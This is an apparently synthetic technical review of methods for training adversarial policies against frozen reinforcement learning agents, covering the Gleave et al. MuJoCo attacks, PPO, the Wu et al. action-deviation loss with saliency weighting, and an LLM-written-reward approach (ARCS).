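# Algorithms for training adversarial opponents against fixed reinforcement learning agents

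## How a fixed victim turns a game into a learning problem for the attacker

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into what it does) to collect more. When the environment is a game, developers often use self-play, in which the agent practises against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent is usually about as strong as it is. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and OpenAI Five, which beat a professional Dota 2 team, both relied on self-play.

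In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed that agents with extensive self-play training can be beaten using little compute. They froze each trained agent, called the victim, and trained a second agent, the adversary, solely to beat it. The behaviour the adversary learns is called an adversarial policy. In two of their games, the adversary won by collapsing on the ground and writhing, without ever touching the victim.

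Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents added small disturbances directly to the agent's input, much like attacks that fool image classifiers by slightly changing pixel values. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, objects that attackers rarely have this access. Other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera picks up, but they cannot add noise directly to its pixels. An opponent in a shared game doesn't need direct access to the victim's input, because the victim observes the opponent's body.

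### From two players to one

The formal setting is a two-player Markov game, which consists of a set of states $S$; an action set for each player, $A_\alpha$ for the adversary and $A_\nu$ for the victim; a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ when the players take those actions in state $s$; and a reward function for each player, $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$. The game is zero-sum if the two rewards always add up to zero. In a simulated wrestling match, the state is the position and velocity of every limb, the actions are torques on joints, and the main reward comes at the end, when one player has won.

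Each player follows a policy, $\pi_\alpha$ or $\pi_\nu$, which assigns probabilities to the available actions in each state. The adversary's value function is its expected discounted future reward from a given state:

$$V_\alpha(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha(s_t, a_{\alpha,t}, a_{\nu,t}, s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes early reward count more than late reward. The expectation is over both players' actions, which makes games harder than ordinary control problems. If the opponent is also learning, the learner's problem changes during training, and a move that worked early can stop working later.

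Freezing the victim stops the target. Consider one time step from the adversary's side. The adversary picks $a_\alpha$. The victim draws $a_\nu$ from $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, a distribution that training the adversary cannot alter. The environment combines the two actions and produces $s'$. To choose well, the adversary only needs the probability of $s'$ given its own action, and averaging over the victim's possible actions supplies that:

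$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

The same averaging gives an expected reward $R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha)$ that depends only on the state and the adversary's action. The victim has become part of the physics, like gravity or friction. What remains, $(S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$, is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning. The adversary's value function now obeys the ordinary recursive equation, named after Richard Bellman, that Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give for any single agent:

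$$V_\alpha(s) = \sum_{a_\alpha} \pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s)\Big(R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha)\, V_\alpha(s')\Big)$$

The attacker cannot solve this equation directly. Gleave and colleagues assume black-box access, meaning the attacker may play against the victim as often as it likes but cannot see the victim's weights or activations. Since $T_\alpha$ depends on $\pi_\nu$, the attacker does not know the dynamics even if it has a perfect copy of the game's rules, and it can learn about them only by playing. If the victim's network carries memory from one step to the next, the state must include that memory. The attacker cannot observe it, so the problem is still single-agent but only partially observable.

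The reduction requires the victim's policy to stay fixed. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is the common case because developers tend to deploy trained models with static weights. They expect safety-critical systems to change least often because real-world testing is expensive.

### Best response and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example, with one state and one move per player. Suppose the victim plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and never changes these probabilities. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An attacker who always plays paper wins against rock and loses to scissors, so it averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game. Always playing rock averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Any mixture of moves earns a weighted average of these three scores, so no strategy earns more than always playing paper.

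Always playing paper is therefore the best response to this victim, the policy that does best against one particular fixed opponent. How much a best response wins tells us how exploitable the victim is. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use the standard definition, which in the notation here reads

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^*_\alpha$$

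where $u_\alpha$ is the adversary's expected payoff and $v^*_\alpha$ is the value of the game to the adversary, meaning what it earns when both sides play a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, the game value is 0, and so the 50/30/20 victim has an exploitability of 0.3. An equilibrium player has an exploitability of 0 and gives an attacker nothing to find.

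An attacker who always plays paper loses every game to a player who always plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1, more than three times that of the victim it beats. Best responses are usually exploitable in this way. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) computed approximate best responses to seven poker programs from records of the programs' play, then played each response against all seven. They measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand; a player who folds every hand loses 750. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand against it, while a near-equilibrium player won only 93. But the same response lost 442 and 701 to two of the other programs and 620 to the near-equilibrium player. The responses to the other six programs all lost to A60.

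Li and Huang hedge by computing the best reply to an opponent who follows the attacker's model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays freely. In one test in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, $p = 0.5$ kept 46% of the full best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. An attacker targeting one frozen victim has no obvious reason to hedge this way, at least until somebody retrains the victim.

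In a large game nobody can compute the exact best response, because that requires traversing the full game tree, and heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{160}$ decision points. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead learns an approximate best response using the same reduction. It fixes one player, treats the rest of the game as a single-agent environment, and runs reinforcement learning with search. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a stronger attacker may exist.

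They also point out a weakness in the measure, since a strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit was to learn, for instance how much training it took. The difficulty of learning an attack therefore belongs beside its win rate.

### How PPO updates a policy

The 2019 attack learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is a policy gradient method. It plays for a while with the current policy, estimates how much better each action was than that policy's average in the same state, and makes the better actions more likely. This difference from the average is called the advantage, and its estimate is written $\hat{A}_t$. To compute it, PPO trains a function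 $V$ to predict the value of each state and calculates the prediction error at every step, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. The estimated advantage of an action is the sum of the errors from that step on, with later errors weighted less. This lets PPO credit a movement for a win many steps later, even when the only reward comes at the end of the match.

The trouble is that gathering experience is expensive, so one wants to reuse each batch several times, and doing this naively can change the policy so much that it falls apart. PPO's remedy is to cap how much an update can gain from changing any one action's probability. Let $r_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the chosen action under the new policy, with parameters $\theta$, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Let $c_t$ be the clipped version of that ratio: equal to it between $1-\epsilon$ and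 $1+\epsilon$, and stuck at the nearer of those two limits outside them. A typical $\epsilon$, the clip range, is 0.2. PPO then maximizes the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(r_t\,\hat{A}_t,\ c_t\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

Suppose the rock-paper-scissors attacker still plays each move a third of the time. It earns 0 on average, so the advantage of paper is 0.3. If an update would raise the probability of paper from 1/3 to 1/2, the ratio is 1.5 and the first term is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The clipped term is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, so the minimum is 0.36. A probability of 0.4 gives the same 0.36, so paper's term offers no reward for going past 0.4 on this batch. The attacker then plays new games with the new policy and can raise the probability by another fifth. Six such rounds take paper from a third to above 99%.

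The minimum handles updates that go the wrong way. If the new policy had cut the probability of paper to 1/6, the ratio would be 0.5, the first term 0.15 and the clipped term 0.24. The minimum is 0.15, so the objective reflects the full drop and its gradient still pushes the probability back up.

Schulman and colleagues tested how much this matters on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. Using no clipping or other penalty scored −0.39, worse than acting at random, mostly because training went badly wrong on one task.

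### The games and the victims

Gleave and colleagues did not train their own victims. They took them from Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, who had built a set of two-player contests in the physics simulator MuJoCo and released the trained agents. The bodies are either humanoids or "ants", four-legged robots with a low centre of mass. Each agent observes its own joints, velocities and contact forces, and the position of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four contests:

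- You Shall Not Pass: a runner and a blocker, both humanoids, start face to face. The runner wins by crossing the finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails to.
- Kick and Defend: a penalty shootout between humanoids. The kicker wins by putting the ball between the posts; otherwise the goalie wins, provided it stays within 3 units of the goal.
- Sumo Humans: two humanoids share a round arena, and a player wins by remaining standing after the other has fallen.
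- Sumo Ants: the same contest with ant bodies.

Two of these rules differ from the originals in ways that help an attacker. In Bansal and colleagues' version, a successful blocker received a reward of +1000 if it was still standing at the end and 0 if it was not. In their sumo game, according to Gleave and colleagues, the match was a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it, whereas the 2019 version counts this as a loss for the player who fell. Under the older rules, an attacker would have received much less reward for making the victim fall from a distance.

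The victims trained in pairs with PPO for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. During roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, they also received small rewards at every step for basics such as standing and moving forward, because an untrained humanoid almost never wins by chance. After that, the reward depended only on winning. Bansal and colleagues found that training only against the newest opponent worked worst, so each agent faced randomly chosen older versions of its rival. In humanoid sumo, agents that trained against only the latest opponent won 25% of their games against the other variants on average, while agents that sampled from the more recent half of their opponent's history won 63%.

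They also noticed a mild form of the weakness that Gleave and colleagues later exploited. Agents that trained for very long against one opponent did well against it but generalized poorly to opponents trained with a different random seed. Training a pool of three policies together helped the humanoids but made little difference to the ants.

### The baseline attack

The attack itself, which later work treats as the baseline, is plain PPO against a frozen opponent:

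1. Load the victim's published weights and freeze them. The attacker only receives the actions the victim takes.
2. Start the adversary from random weights.
3. Run eight copies of the game in parallel until they have produced 16,384 time steps. The adversary's reward is zero until a match ends, then positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.
4. Estimate advantages with a discount of 0.99, and update the adversary with PPO at clip range 0.2, making four passes over the batch.
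5. Repeat from step 3 up to 20 million time steps, which comes to about 1,220 updates.
6. Do all of this with five random seeds, keep the best of the five adversaries, and play 1,000 test matches.

The attacker trained for twenty million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training. One run took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues chose the main learning settings with a random search of 100 samples on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. The search did not include You Shall Not Pass, where they got their best-known result. The headline win rates in step 6 come from the best of five runs, and a typical run does somewhat worse.

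The attacker trains with nearly the same algorithm and reward that produced the victims, but its opponent stays fixed. In an interview with Filan (2020) on the podcast AXRP, Gleave contrasts self-play, where each side might train for something like 100,000 steps before its opponent changes, with training for 20 million steps against a fixed opponent. He regards the resulting policy as reasonably close to a best response. Starting the attacker from a random policy also seems to matter. When his team started instead from one of the victim's self-play opponents, which already won often, further training against the frozen victim did not improve it. The pair had reached a local equilibrium, stable against small changes in either policy but not against a very different opponent. Gleave had not expected the random start to work, because the reward was so sparse and the victim so capable, and he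 credits his co-author Michael Dennis with persisting stubbornly.

### What the adversaries did

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of matches against the runner, while the normal self-play blocker won 47%. The 86% figure is the most quoted in the field, but it was measured against a single frozen network, the only victim available for this game. Reruns have produced lower win rates, such as 71% in the Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. For the other games, slides that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues prepared for a talk on *Adversarial Policies* give figures against one victim each. The table compares these figures with the results of two controls, an opponent that moves at random and one that applies no force to its joints.

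| Game | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins | Random or motionless opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | up to 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

Random and limp opponents serve as controls for whether any opponent lying on the floor would confuse the victim. They also end up on the floor, but in You Shall Not Pass they almost never win. The evidence is weaker in Kick and Defend because the goalie wins whenever the kicker fails, so even a limp goalie can win a good share of the games, and the normal goalie already wins 80%. Gleave told Filan that his team tried the kicker as the adversary in early experiments but put the goalie first because it was working a little better. He suspects that an adversarial kicker exists but is much harder to train, since it would have to make the goalie malfunction and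 then still score.

In Sumo, an adversary that falls over loses, so the adversary learned instead to kneel in a stable position at the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches. The adversary won 62% and 45% of matches against the other two victims, less often than normal opponents did. Even so, it is surprising that kneeling motionless worked about as well as wrestling.

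To test whether the adversaries win through what the victim observes, Gleave and colleagues masked the victims, keeping their weights the same but freezing their reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary beat the unmasked runner in 86% of matches, but the masked runner won 99% of its matches against the same adversary. Masking did not help in general, since the normal blocker won 78% of its matches against the masked runner, up from 47% against the unmasked one. So the unmasked runner lost to the adversary because of how its network responded to the adversary's posture, not because the adversary physically blocked it.

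These results form a cycle. The adversary beats the sighted victim, the masked victim beats the adversary, the normal opponent beats the masked victim, and the sighted victim and the normal opponent are roughly evenly matched. In real football, by contrast, professionals reliably beat amateurs. Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats a stronger opponent will also beat weaker ones, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that this may be why it produces agents with such weaknesses.

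It is less clear what goes wrong inside the victim. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to those that occur against a normal opponent. Under this model, the activations against the adversary were the least likely. But those against random opponents were only slightly more likely, and random opponents hardly ever win outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activations cannot fully explain the adversary's success. In the interview, Gleave guessed that a kicker learns to react to cues such as which way the goalie is facing, and that an adversary can exaggerate such a cue until the kicker's normally sensible reaction makes it lose its balance.

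Gleave and colleagues also proposed that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. In the two sumo games they compared, a humanoid opponent contributes 24 numbers to the victim's observation and an ant contributes 15, and the adversaries did far worse with ants. This fits the hypothesis, but ants are also harder to knock over than humanoids. Gleave concedes this to Filan, adding that an ant stays up under more or less constant torque while a humanoid has to keep balancing. Bansal and colleagues had remarked that an ant moving at random is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas a humanoid moving at random falls within a few steps. Filan proposed letting an ant attack a humanoid, which would separate the two explanations, but none of the released victims had trained for such a match. The effect of observation size therefore remains a plausible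 guess.

### What the baseline ignores or assumes

The baseline attacker receives every action the victim takes, but its objective uses only a single signal per match. It therefore learns no more from a victim that staggers and recovers than from one that walks easily to the finish line. In their slides, Gleave and colleagues ask whether one can do better than standard PPO, and point to an attack that adds a second objective based on the victim's actions.

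Rewarding the adversary for its own wins also assumes that what is good for the adversary is bad for the victim. This is true in a zero-sum game, but in a game where both sides can do well or both can do badly, an adversary that maximizes its own reward may leave the victim unharmed. Even the original MuJoCo contests were not strictly zero-sum, since Bansal and colleagues gave both wrestlers −1000 for a draw.

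The adversary explores only through the random noise in its own actions, and Gleave and colleagues set PPO's optional bonus for more varied behaviour to zero. Starting from random weights, the adversary has to find its first wins by chance. Gleave suspects that this procedure misses other adversarial policies, because most steps from a random start do not lead to a policy that can beat a capable victim.

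The last two assumptions are that the adversary doesn't need to avoid detection and that the attacker controls its agent's every action throughout the match. Anyone watching, or a program that flags unusual activations, could notice a blocker that lies down as soon as the match starts. An attacker who has only partly compromised someone else's agent would not have full control of its actions.

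## Pushing the victim away from its normal actions

The baseline attack rewards the adversary only at the end of each match. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) keeps PPO and the reward for winning, but adds a term at every time step that grows when the adversary's behaviour changes what the victim does next.

An attacker could be trained with a special reward for each game, such as points for making the runner stumble, but that work would start over with every new game. Rewarding the attacker for pushing the victim away from its normal actions avoids this, but assumes that self-play has taught the victim the best action in each state. If so, any other action in nearly the same state is worse, and an attacker in any two-player contest can do harm simply by making the victim act differently. The assumption is strong, and the evidence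 on it is mixed.

### The action-deviation loss

Take one time step $t$ from a match that the attacker has recorded. The victim observed $o_\nu^t$ and took the action $a_\nu^t$, while the adversary took the action $a_\alpha^t$. At the next step the victim observed $o_\nu^{t+1}$ and responded with $a_\nu^{t+1}$. PPO now adjusts the adversary's policy, and the adjusted policy would have chosen a slightly different action at step $t$, written $\hat a_\alpha^t$. The victim would then have observed something slightly different, $\hat o_\nu^{t+1}$, and might have responded with another action, $\hat a_\nu^{t+1}$. The added term compares the two versions of step $t+1$:

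$$L_{ad} = \|\hat a_\nu^{t+1} - a_\nu^{t+1}\|_1 \;-\; \|\hat o_\nu^{t+1} - o_\nu^{t+1}\|_1$$

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences over all entries. The adversary maximizes $L_{ad}$, even though Wu and colleagues call it a loss. The first term measures how far the victim's next action moves, and the second term subtracts how far its next observation moves.

In Pong, for example, the victim's action has two entries and its observation has 13. Suppose one alternative move by the adversary would change the two action entries by 0.5 and 0.1, and the observation by 0.15 in total. Then $L_{ad}$ is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. Another move might change the action by 0.9 and the observation by 0.7, which gives 0.2. The attack favors the first move because its $L_{ad}$ is higher, even though the second changes the victim's action more.

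The subtraction is there because a victim should act differently when it observes a different situation. For example, a goalkeeper who dives left because the ball went left has made no mistake. The second part therefore rewards the adversary only when a small change in the observation produces a large change in the victim's behaviour. The adversary can produce such a change only indirectly, by altering the observation features that describe its own body, which are 4 of the 13 in Pong and 24 of the 380 in You Shall Not Pass.

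Wu and colleagues weighted the two parts equally, then multiplied the observation penalty by 2, 3 and 4. The win rates hardly changed in either game. They did not try a weight below 1, so it is unclear whether the attack needs the penalty.

The comparison action $a_\nu^{t+1}$ comes from matches against the most recent version of the adversary. Wu and colleagues describe it as the action the victim is supposed to take, which is accurate only early in training. Once a victim staggers whenever the adversary lies down, the recorded action is a stagger, and the term rewards the adversary for pushing the victim away from staggering, possibly back towards walking.

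### Two learned networks

The attacker has a record of what happened, but the alternative version of step $t+1$ never took place. Working out $\hat o_\nu^{t+1}$ requires the game's dynamics, and working out $\hat a_\nu^{t+1}$ requires the victim's policy. With black-box access the attacker has neither, so Wu and colleagues train a network for each. The transition model $H$ predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The policy model $F$ copies the victim by mapping an observation to an action. Chaining them fills in the missing quantities:

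$$\hat o_\nu^{t+1} = H(o_\nu^t, a_\nu^t, \hat a_\alpha^t), \qquad \hat a_\nu^{t+1} = F(\hat o_\nu^{t+1})$$

$F$ and $H$ are both differentiable, so the gradient of $L_{ad}$ can pass back through them to the adversary's action and then to its policy weights. Replaying the step in a simulator would give the outcome of one alternative action, but it would not directly give the direction in which to adjust the action.

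The two networks learn from the recorded matches by ordinary supervised learning:

$$L_F = \big\|\big(|F(o_\nu^t) - a_\nu^t| - \varepsilon_a\big)^+\big\|_2^2, \qquad L_H = \big\|\big(|H(o_\nu^t, a_\nu^t, a_\alpha^t) - o_\nu^{t+1}| - \varepsilon_s\big)^+\big\|_2^2$$

The plus sign turns negative numbers into zero. An error smaller than the tolerance $\varepsilon$ therefore has no penalty, and a larger one is penalized by the square of its excess. With $\varepsilon_a = 0.05$, an error of 0.04 in one action entry has no penalty, and an error of 0.25 has a penalty of 0.04. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to minimize the largest error over all entries, but it is not differentiable, so they use this penalty instead.

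Wu and colleagues set the tolerance for observations to 1 in You Shall Not Pass, against 0.01 in Pong. With a tolerance of 1, the transition model $H$ could be wrong by almost 1 in each of the 380 features without any training loss, while $L_{ad}$ would count the same errors as an observation change of nearly 380. Wu and colleagues checked the policy model by replacing it with the victim's true network, but they ran no such test for the transition model. Both models also output a single prediction, although the victim's policy and the game can be random, and the researchers accepted this bias to save computation.

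The full training loop runs as follows:

1. Initialize the adversary's policy, its value function, $H$ and $F$.
2. Play a batch of matches against the frozen victim, recording the observations and actions of both players and the adversary's rewards.
3. Estimate the advantage of each of the adversary's actions from the rewards and the value function.
4. Update $H$ and $F$ on this batch.
5. Use the updated $F$ to compute a weight $\lambda_t$ for every time step.
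6. Update the adversary's policy to maximize the average of the PPO objective plus $\lambda_t L_{ad}$.
7. Update the value function, and return to step 2 until training reaches 20 million time steps in You Shall Not Pass or 4 million in Pong.

$H$ learns from games that the old policy played but predicts what happens under the new one. Wu and colleagues argue that this mismatch does little harm because PPO changes the policy only slightly at each update.

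The baseline attack receives only the victim's actions, but this loop also needs everything the victim observes. Wu and colleagues consider this realistic because both players are in the same environment. This assumption nearly holds in Pong, where an observation describes the two paddles and the ball. In You Shall Not Pass, however, the victim also observes its own joint velocities and contact forces, which an opponent normally cannot see. An attacker with a local copy of the game can read these values from the simulator. An attacker playing over a network would have to infer them, which Wu and colleagues concede would make the attack harder.

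### Weighting each step by saliency

In a Pong match, the four features that describe the adversary matter a great deal to the victim's network at some moments and very little at others. Wu and colleagues reasoned that changing the adversary's behaviour is worthwhile only when those features matter, so they gave $L_{ad}$ a weight that varies over time.

The calculation starts with saliency, a gradient-based measure of how much each input feature affects a network's output. Since the attacker cannot see inside the victim, it uses the copy $F$. For each feature $i$ of the observation it adds up the derivatives of all the action entries:

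$$\tilde g_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial F_j(o_\nu^t)}{\partial o_{\nu,i}^t}$$

Next comes a mask $M$, a vector with a 1 for each feature that describes the adversary and a 0 for every other feature. Multiplying the observation, the saliency vector and the mask entry by entry (written $\odot$) sets everything to zero except the adversary's features, and scales each of those by its saliency. The attacker feeds this reduced observation to $F$ and compares the result with the action for the full observation:

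$$I_t = \big\|F(o_\nu^t) - F\big(o_\nu^t \odot (\tilde g \odot M)\big)\big\|_\infty, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{1}{1+I_t}$$

The subscript $\infty$ means that $I_t$ is the largest difference in any single entry of the action. If the adversary's features alone reproduce the victim's action, $I_t$ is close to 0 and the weight is close to 1. If the action changes a lot when the other features are removed, the victim was mostly responding to the ball or to its own body, and the weight drops. For example, an $I_t$ of 4 gives a weight of 0.2. Wu and colleagues then normalize the weights to between 0 and 1 to limit the influence of extreme values.

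$I_t$ can also be small because the victim does almost the same thing whatever it observes. Its output for the reduced observation then matches its output for the full one, so $I_t$ is close to 0 and the weight is at its maximum, although the adversary cannot influence this victim. The problem is easy to check with a toy victim that observes one feature for the environment and one for the adversary, both equal to 1. Its action is $w_e$ times the first plus $w_a$ times the second. The saliency of the adversary's feature is $w_a$, so the reduced observation is $(0, w_a)$ and $I = |w_e + w_a - w_a^2|$.

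| Toy victim | $w_e$ | $w_a$ | $I$ | Weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to the adversary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Responds to nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Responds only to the environment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Responds only to the adversary, three times as strongly | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.14 |

With the unresponsive victim, the action part of $L_{ad}$ has no gradient, so only the observation penalty remains, at full weight. It pushes the adversary to keep the victim's observation unchanged, which can only slow the search for something better. The weight is also wrong in the last row, where the victim that the adversary can influence most gets the lowest weight, because the formula multiplies the features by their saliency instead of keeping them. The size of the gradient with respect to the adversary's features would rank these four victims correctly, with values of 1, 0, 0 and 3.

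Real networks are not linear, and $F$ never trains on observations in which most entries are zero, so its output for them may mean little. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) avoids this problem in an attack that sends false queue lengths to a traffic-light controller. The attacker sees only one approach to the junction, and its copy of the controller has the other inputs set to zero in both training and the attack. This copy agreed with the real controller about 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a copy given all the inputs, and the attack still worked.

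### Win rates and ablations

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on the released runner from You Shall Not Pass and on a Pong player they trained through self-play in Roboschool, OpenAI's robot simulator. They ran each method from eight random starts and reported the average. In You Shall Not Pass, their adversary won about 60% of matches and the baseline attack won just above 50%. In Pong, their adversary won 100% and the baseline 90%. The new attack also learned faster. It needed 11 million steps to win half of its matches in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 20 million for the baseline, and 1.0 million steps in Pong, compared with 1.3 million. Its win rate also varied less between runs.

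The ordinary self-play blocker won 47% of its matches against this runner. The average baseline adversary did barely better, and adding the extra term raised its win rate to about 13 points above the ordinary blocker's. The ten-point gain over the baseline is smaller than the spread in the baseline's own win rates across papers, which range from about 50% to 86%.

To find out which parts of the method matter, Wu and colleagues changed them one at a time in You Shall Not Pass:

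| Version of the attack | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline, without the added term | just above 50% |
| Constant weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.08 | about 50% |
| Saliency weight, with any of three saliency methods | about 60% |
| Weight from randomly generated saliency scores | about 40% |
| Saliency weight, with the victim's true network in place of the copy | about 60% |

The three saliency methods were the plain gradient; integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input; and SmoothGrad, which averages them over noisy copies of the input. All three did equally well, which suggests that the choice doesn't matter much. The last row shows that errors in the copy $F$ did not limit the attack, and the same was true in Pong.

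The constant weights are a weak test because all of them are small. The formula for $\lambda$ gives a value as low as 0.08 only when $I$ reaches 11.5, while joint torques for humanoids of this kind run from −0.4 to 0.4. The saliency weights were therefore probably several times larger than any constant in the comparison, unless the normalization shrank them a great deal. A constant of 0.5 might have done as well as saliency. The random weights are some evidence against this, since an attack that applied the added term at arbitrary moments did worse than one without it. Comparing the saliency weight with a constant equal to its average would settle this, but Wu and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

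Only the choice of distance measure clearly mattered. When Wu and colleagues replaced their distance measures with the Euclidean distance, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell below the baseline's. Using the sum of absolute differences throughout came very close to the full method, and they regard the two as interchangeable. They think the Euclidean distance failed because it imposes too weak a penalty for the 380-dimensional observations. Consistent with this, it worked as well as the other measures in Pong, which has 13 features.

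### Is a different action a worse one?

The method depends on the victim doing worse when it departs from the actions it learned in self-play. The masked runner from 2019 is a counterexample. Losing sight of its opponent changed its actions, which let it beat the adversary that had defeated the normal runner.

Self-play can also teach an agent habits that work poorly against anyone but its training partner. *Territory Paint Wars*, a 2026 paper on the failures of competitive PPO, describes an example from a two-player game of the same name. After 8,000 episodes of self-play, an agent won 73.5% of games against a random opponent, but after 12,000 episodes it won only 21.6%. It kept winning about half of its games against its training partner throughout this decline, so the self-play results did not reveal the problem. An attacker who pushed this agent away from its usual actions might well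 have led it to better ones.

Changing the victim's action often has no effect on the result. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pong. After hitting the ball towards the other side, a player can move at random for a few steps without affecting the result. The saliency weight doesn't filter out such moments, because it concerns whether the victim's action depends on the adversary, and a victim can respond strongly to its opponent even when its response doesn't matter.

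Attacks that alter the victim's input directly offer a cleaner test, because researchers have compared an attack that only maximizes the change in action with attacks that learn to lower the victim's reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced the first kind, called maximal action difference. The attack makes a small, bounded change to the input, chosen to make the policy's distribution over actions differ most from the original. It needs no estimate of how good the actions are, and it usually did more damage than random noise or an attack guided by such an estimate.

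*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compares it with two learned attacks on simulated robots. SA-RL trains an attacker with reinforcement learning to choose the altered inputs. PA-AD trains an attacker to choose the direction in which to push the victim's policy, then computes the input that moves the policy furthest in that direction. The table gives the victim's average reward, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

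| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | −872 | −2580 |

Maximizing the change in action clearly harms the performance of all four robots, but on Walker it barely beats random noise, and the learned attacks are far stronger on every robot. On Atari games, where the inputs are images, the action-difference attack is sometimes the stronger one. Against one agent playing Seaquest, SA-RL failed to learn a useful attack and left the score at 1752, while the action-difference attack cut it to 46. In Boxing, however, the action-difference attack only lowered another agent's score from its normal 96 to 95, while PA-AD lowered it to 19.

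The theory behind PA-AD shows that the best attack lies at the outer edge of what the attacker can make the victim do, so the attacker should push as far as possible once it knows the direction. Choosing the direction requires information about the victim's reward, which $L_{ad}$ does not contain. In the attack by Wu and colleagues, that information can come only from the ordinary PPO objective, through the adversary's wins and losses. This may be one reason the added term helps only a little. The PA-AD experiments differ from theirs, however, because the PA-AD attacker edits the victim's input freely within a limit, whereas an opponent has to produce the change with its own body.

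### Rewards written by a language model

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARCS, a system in which a large language model writes the adversary's reward function as Python code. ARCS later adds a bonus for making the victim deviate from its normal actions at critical states, where a bad action would hurt the victim most.

Language models were already writing rewards for ordinary robot training. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the best-known system, Eureka, has GPT-4 generate hundreds of candidate functions and tests them in fast parallel simulation. *AED* (2025) had applied the idea to attacks on driving policies a few months before ARCS, with people watching videos of the resulting accidents and picking the best and worst reward functions. ARCS gives this selection to a second language model. Its reward search works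 like this:

1. A prompt describes the game, the meaning of each entry in the observation and the conditions for winning. OpenAI's GPT-4o returns four candidate reward functions.
2. An adversary trains briefly with each candidate. The system records its win rate and the size of each component of the reward along the way.
3. GPT-4o, now acting as the evaluator, picks the best candidate from these records.
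4. The winning function and its record go into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats for four rounds.

The search takes 32 calls to the language model and 16 short training runs. The attacker then trains with the chosen reward, $R$, using PPO.

For humanoid sumo, the final function combines a score for standing with a score for fighting. The weight on fighting is 0.3 plus 0.7 times the adversary's current win rate, so a beginner earns most of its reward for staying upright, and the weight on fighting reaches 65% once the adversary wins half its matches. The fighting score rises as the adversary gets closer to its opponent, gains a better position in the ring or makes the opponent tilt. The adversary also receives a bonus for winning and a small penalty for using energy.

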